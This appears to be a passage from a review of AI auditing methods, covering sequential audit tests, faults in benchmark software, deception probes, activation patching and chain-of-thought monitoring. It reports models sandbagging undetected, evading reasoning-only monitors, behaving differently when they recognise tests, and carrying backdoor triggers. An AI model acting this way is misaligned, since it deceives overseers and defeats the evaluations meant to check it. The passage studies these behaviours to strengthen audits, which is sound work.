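so the auditor cannot expect to make money, however they choose the cases and whenever they stop. As in the audit of token counts, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so an auditor who does reach $20 can reject the model's hypothesis. Three wrong answers in a row are enough, and if the system is right 70% of the time on these inputs, it takes about 20 cases on average.

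Once the auditor has used the budget of m cases, another bet begins with a new dollar, this time that the system correctly answers more than 90% of the inputs the auditor is choosing. If the bet is on 95%, each right answer multiplies the money by about 1.06 and each wrong answer halves it, so the system could pass after 56 right answers in a row. The bet has to wait because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a weak spot before the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test's chance of correctly passing the system sooner is no higher than the error rate the test allows.

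The meaning of a pass depends on how strong the auditor's strategy is. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a strategy always eventually settles on a weak spot when there is one, then with a large enough budget the auditor's hypothesis is false exactly when the system has no weak spot. Rejecting the hypothesis would then certify the whole system. If the strategy is weaker, the system may pass only because the auditor looked in the wrong places.

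They planted a violation by simulating a system that did worse on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones, and gave the system to several automated auditors. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often than those with fixed plans, which often passed the system. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories but still learned to concentrate on those with lower agreement.

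This approach makes the auditor's strength explicit in the conclusion, but the guarantee from a pass still depends on two assumptions about the system. A weak spot must be common enough to count, at least 5% of inputs in these experiments, so the guarantee would not cover a rare trigger. The system must also perform on test inputs as it would on the same inputs in use, which a model that recognises tests may not do. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditors' quality to future work, and planted violations are one way to measure it.

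### When the audit itself produces the result

Faults in an audit's software can produce a convincing result that has little to do with the model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this while checking five safety benchmarks with two small models. Their software edited the benchmark questions to see whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the wording did. They describe five kinds of failure:

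- **Edits that have no effect.** On two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the program that scored the model. A score that stayed the same would have looked like evidence of a stable benchmark.
- **Misread answers.** The software could read only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness, and counted the other 56% as wrong.
- **Unfaithful scoring.** One model scored 99% on a test of stereotypes, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant almost the opposite.
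- **Broken pairing.** Software that calculates uncertainty should compare each edited question with its original. If it samples them separately, the margin of error can be badly wrong.
- **Misinterpreted measures.** One model's answers didn't change when the researchers changed the demographic group in a question. This could mean that the model was fair or that the test didn't work, and the measure could not distinguish them.

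The researchers introduced one of the scoring faults themselves while fixing another problem, and noticed it only when they inspected individual scores. They then applied six checks to all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and no combination qualified as confirmed evidence. Two of the checks were still only proposals, so no combination could have passed, and the result doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad.

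An auditor can catch some of these faults by planting a violation in the data. If the software clears a record that contains an obvious violation, the auditor knows something is wrong before testing the model. Li and colleagues considered planting faults in their software, but chose to record the ones they encountered, because planting requires knowing in advance which faults to look for. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a broader search on cybersecurity benchmarks, with 120 checks for 15 kinds of failure. It separates whether a fault occurred from how much it changed the score, since auditors can often establish that a fault occurred without being able to measure its effect.

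An automated auditor's results can depend heavily on what it reads beforehand, even when the software works. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. They paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two audited models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and generally ran 20 audits of each pair under each condition. Judge models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

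When the auditor could consult a real codebase for inspiration, average scores for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. When the auditor instead received records of the audited model's work on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of this increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, and the increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms. Neither resource consistently changed scores for the other two behaviours.

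Auditors often use real code to make tests more realistic, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. The audited models may have behaved better because the tasks seemed more realistic, or the code may have limited the auditor to scenarios with less temptation to cheat. If the code limited the scenarios, the audit would have had less power to detect cheating even though its tests were more realistic. Researchers could investigate by repeating the comparison on a model with a planted tendency to cheat in realistic tasks. They would need to measure an auditor's power again whenever they changed its materials, because a success rate from one set-up may not apply to another.

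An automated auditor may also refuse to do the audit. Slater and colleagues excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's results on harmful compliance because its safeguards blocked their requests unless the auditor had the codebase. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that auditors who refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, make the audited model look safer than it is. Auditing a model known to comply with harmful requests would expose this problem, because an auditor that refused to make the requests would pass that model.

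## What evidence from inside the model adds

A model trying to pass an audit can control its output, but it probably has much less control over the activations that produce it. An auditor with white-box access can look for signs of a violation in those activations without assuming that the model is answering honestly, but has to assume instead that they would recognise the signs. Researchers can test this assumption on models with known faults, but it's most likely to fail for kinds of violation that nobody has seen before.

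### Three ways to look inside

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. If **a** is the list of activations at some point in the model, the probe calculates a weighted sum, **w**·**a** + b, and converts it into a probability. To choose the weights **w** and the constant b, researchers need activations they have already labelled, for example as honest or deceptive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a method developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researchers have a model state the same fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once while pretending to be an honest person and once while pretending to be a deceptive one. Because the words are identical, a probe can tell the two cases apart only by how the instruction changes the model's activations. An auditor can then look for the same pattern when the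 model answers real questions.

A probe can show that the activations contain information about deception, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The auditor runs the model on two different inputs, copies the activations at one point in the model from one run into the other, and sees whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an office assistant uses a forbidden password only when the activity log is off. The auditor copies activations from a run with the log off into a run with the log on. If the assistant then uses the password, those activations help to cause the violation. But the auditor needed an input that already produced the violation, so patching is better at explaining a known violation than at finding a new one.

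The auditor can also compare the model's internal workings before and after training. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, suggest doing this to show that the mechanism behind a safe behaviour appeared during safety training. An auditor could look for unwanted changes in the same way. If a deception probe rarely responds to the earlier version but often responds to the later one, the auditor knows which stage of training to investigate. The comparison would not reveal a fault that was present before that stage. It also requires a copy of the earlier model, which developers may not want to share.

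### How well probes detect deception

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in realistic scenarios involving concealment, and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

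Other researchers got much lower scores when the test examples differed from the training examples. The table includes results from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) and Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026).

| Source | Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Part of each test dataset | The rest of that dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets |
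| Natarajan and colleagues | General instructions to be honest or deceptive | The same ten datasets | 0.689 on average |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Instructed honesty and deception | More examples of the same kind | Up to 1.000 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Instructed honesty and deception | Two other datasets combined | At most 0.722 |
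| Kumar | Deception in varied styles | Styles absent from the training examples | 0.979–0.983 on average |

On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the general probe used by Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average across all ten to 0.797, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match, which an auditor looking for an unknown violation can't do.

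Some of these failures may be avoidable. Kumar attributes the fragility of ordinary probes to narrow training data, and training on more varied data largely removed it. However, detecting a familiar kind of deception in a new style is easier than detecting a new kind of deception. Larger models may also help. On a role-playing dataset, the best probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scored 0.706, while an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964.

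Even a perfect score on familiar examples may not show what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to identify the true answer to a question. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the one it will give, so a probe could learn to find either. In one case, two probes scored perfectly on new honest examples, but on the same deceptive trials one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. We would expect a score that low from a probe that had learned to find the answer the model was about to give. Probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, but this training requires already having examples of the model deceiving.

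A probe that performs as reported can still raise too many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe with a 1% false-positive rate checks a million answers. It will catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive answers, but will also flag about 10,000 honest ones. An auditor would need a second method to tell them apart.

### Estimating how often violations occur

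Srivastava, who proved the limits on black-box testing described earlier, also calculates how many samples an auditor with a probe would need. The probe's sensitivity is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone. Its quality is γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the average harm in use to within ε, with a probability of error of at most η, the theorem says it is enough to collect

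18/(γ²ε²) · ln(12/η)

samples from use and the same number from tests. With γ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each.

The published proof contains a mistake, so the theorem does not guarantee this. Srivastava corrects the estimated harm for the probe's errors but ignores how common the triggers are. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, every trigger causes harm and nothing else does, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true average harm is 10%, but the formula gives about 1.2%, however many samples the auditor collects.

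An auditor who can see the harm in each sample doesn't need the probe anyway. They can simply average the harm, and a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses shows that 738 samples from use would be enough for the same accuracy. A probe is more useful when the harm is hard to see. If it flags a share q of the samples, the estimated share of triggers is

(q − (1 − specificity))/γ.

This part of the method is sound. If the same probe flags 14% of samples, the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8, or 5%. By the same inequality, about 1,150 samples would put this estimate within five percentage points of the true value 95% of the time.

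The calculation requires the auditor to know the probe's accuracy and to have samples from real use, which don't exist before release. Suppose that 30% of inputs trigger an unfamiliar kind of violation, and that the probe detects only 20% of these instead of the 90% the auditor assumes. It will then flag 13% of samples (20% of the 30%, plus 10% of the other 70%), and the auditor will estimate that fewer than 4% are triggers. More samples would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

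Researchers measure sensitivity on violations they have already labelled. An auditor who applies the result to a new kind of violation assumes that both kinds look alike inside the model. That assumption could be false for a model that deceives in a new way, so the audit can still be circular. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a provider could also deliberately train a model to produce whatever internal pattern an auditor expects, without that pattern playing any part in the model's safety.

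### Looking without labelled examples

Auditors would depend less on labelled examples if they had a tool to reveal all the concepts a model uses, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do this. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, and an auditor could search the list for anything suspicious.

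Seth and Sankarapu cite several disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. In practical tasks, sparse autoencoders have done worse than linear probes, and in one study they failed to beat random baselines. Researchers have also found that steering a model with sparse autoencoder features is fragile, and that automatically labelled features are poor at detecting deception. Google DeepMind's researchers lowered the priority of their work on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a more encouraging result from Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams with inside access found a hidden objective, although they knew there was something to find.

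Auditors can also search for violations by changing the activations directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that this can expose some faults more easily than searching for the right input. For example, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase that triggers a backdoor might find a small change to the activations that has the same effect. The auditor has to recognise the bad behaviour but doesn't need to know what it looks like inside the model. If no small change produces the behaviour, ruling out a backdoor still requires assuming that the real trigger wouldn't cause a larger change. Changing the activations can also produce behaviour that no real input would cause.

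Evidence from inside the model can sometimes support a claim that a disposition is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. As with Santos-Grueiro's bound, the auditor must assume that a better classifier would also fail. Auditors will often be unable to use this argument, because a capable model's activations usually encode what users have said about themselves, whether or not the model panders to them.

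### Written reasoning

Auditors can also read a model's chain of thought without special tools, but it gives only a partial view of the model's reasoning because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being evaluated in only 0.8%.

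In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. This monitor did worse than it had with Sol, mostly because Astra often wrote very little reasoning or none. When Astra wrote more, most of the difference disappeared. But it remained in two of the tests, because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the researchers' intervention had influenced.

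Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, so an auditor could have learned nothing from the text about how it reached that answer.

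OpenAI then instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems without being noticed. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. However, when told to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to catch such sandbagging. This is worrying because sandbagging may involve no suspicious action, only a wrong answer, which leaves the reasoning as the main evidence. Most of these results show what Astra can do when asked, but OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitoring.

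OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But successfully hidden reasoning would look innocent, so this result depends on how well OpenAI's methods can detect it. Researchers could test those methods by planting hidden messages in some of the records.

Less informative reasoning also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its violations. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop in detection seems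 unlikely if the monitor can see the models' actions, but readers can't rule it out without knowing the monitor's detection rate for each model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Evidence from inside the model may become more urgently needed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

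### What laws ask for and what auditors can check

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors need white-box access, along with information about how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers fear that this would expose their weights and trade secrets. Auditors could run their tools through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Legal duties of confidentiality, like those of financial auditors, would further protect developers.

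Apollo Research asks more specifically for outside evaluators to get the raw chain of thought, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. If a developer steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo's experiments with OpenAI on evaluation awareness, for example, required editing the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't allow. Apollo would benefit from this change because it performs such evaluations, but outsiders can't verify a developer's evidence from inside the model without comparable access.

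Some rules are already based on the assumption that evaluators have evidence from inside the model. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. According to Apollo Research, the Code's definition of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations.

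Seth and Sankarapu looked for this kind of mismatch in 21 governance instruments, including laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They compared the access each instrument seems to presume with the access outside auditors routinely get. They rated 16 as only partly verifiable, even with better access arrangements, and three as requiring access auditors don't have in practice. They rated Singapore's testing framework highest because many of its claims concern things auditors can measure from outputs, such as bias. They did not rate the remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution.

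These ratings depend partly on interpretation, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the instruments against the primary legal text. They rate California's SB 53 as unverifiable because they read its requirement to report on catastrophic risks as presuming that developers can establish that a model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a developer can comply without establishing this. Part of the gap is therefore between what the law requires and what the public might infer when a company complies.

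Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for claims that a capability is present, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives or never deceives. They think methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are too immature to support those claims alone. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a claim with a probe, a patching experiment and a before-and-after comparison, and an independent verifier reproduces all three. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on scenarios the developer hasn't seen. Faking three results would be harder than faking one, but all three could miss a violation unlike any in the verifier's scenarios.

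The trial would also cover only claims that the verifier can test on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. It would exclude a bare claim that a model has no hidden objectives, although auditors most need evidence from inside the model for claims of this kind. The trial could still show whether different laboratories get the same results from these methods. If the results differ, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.
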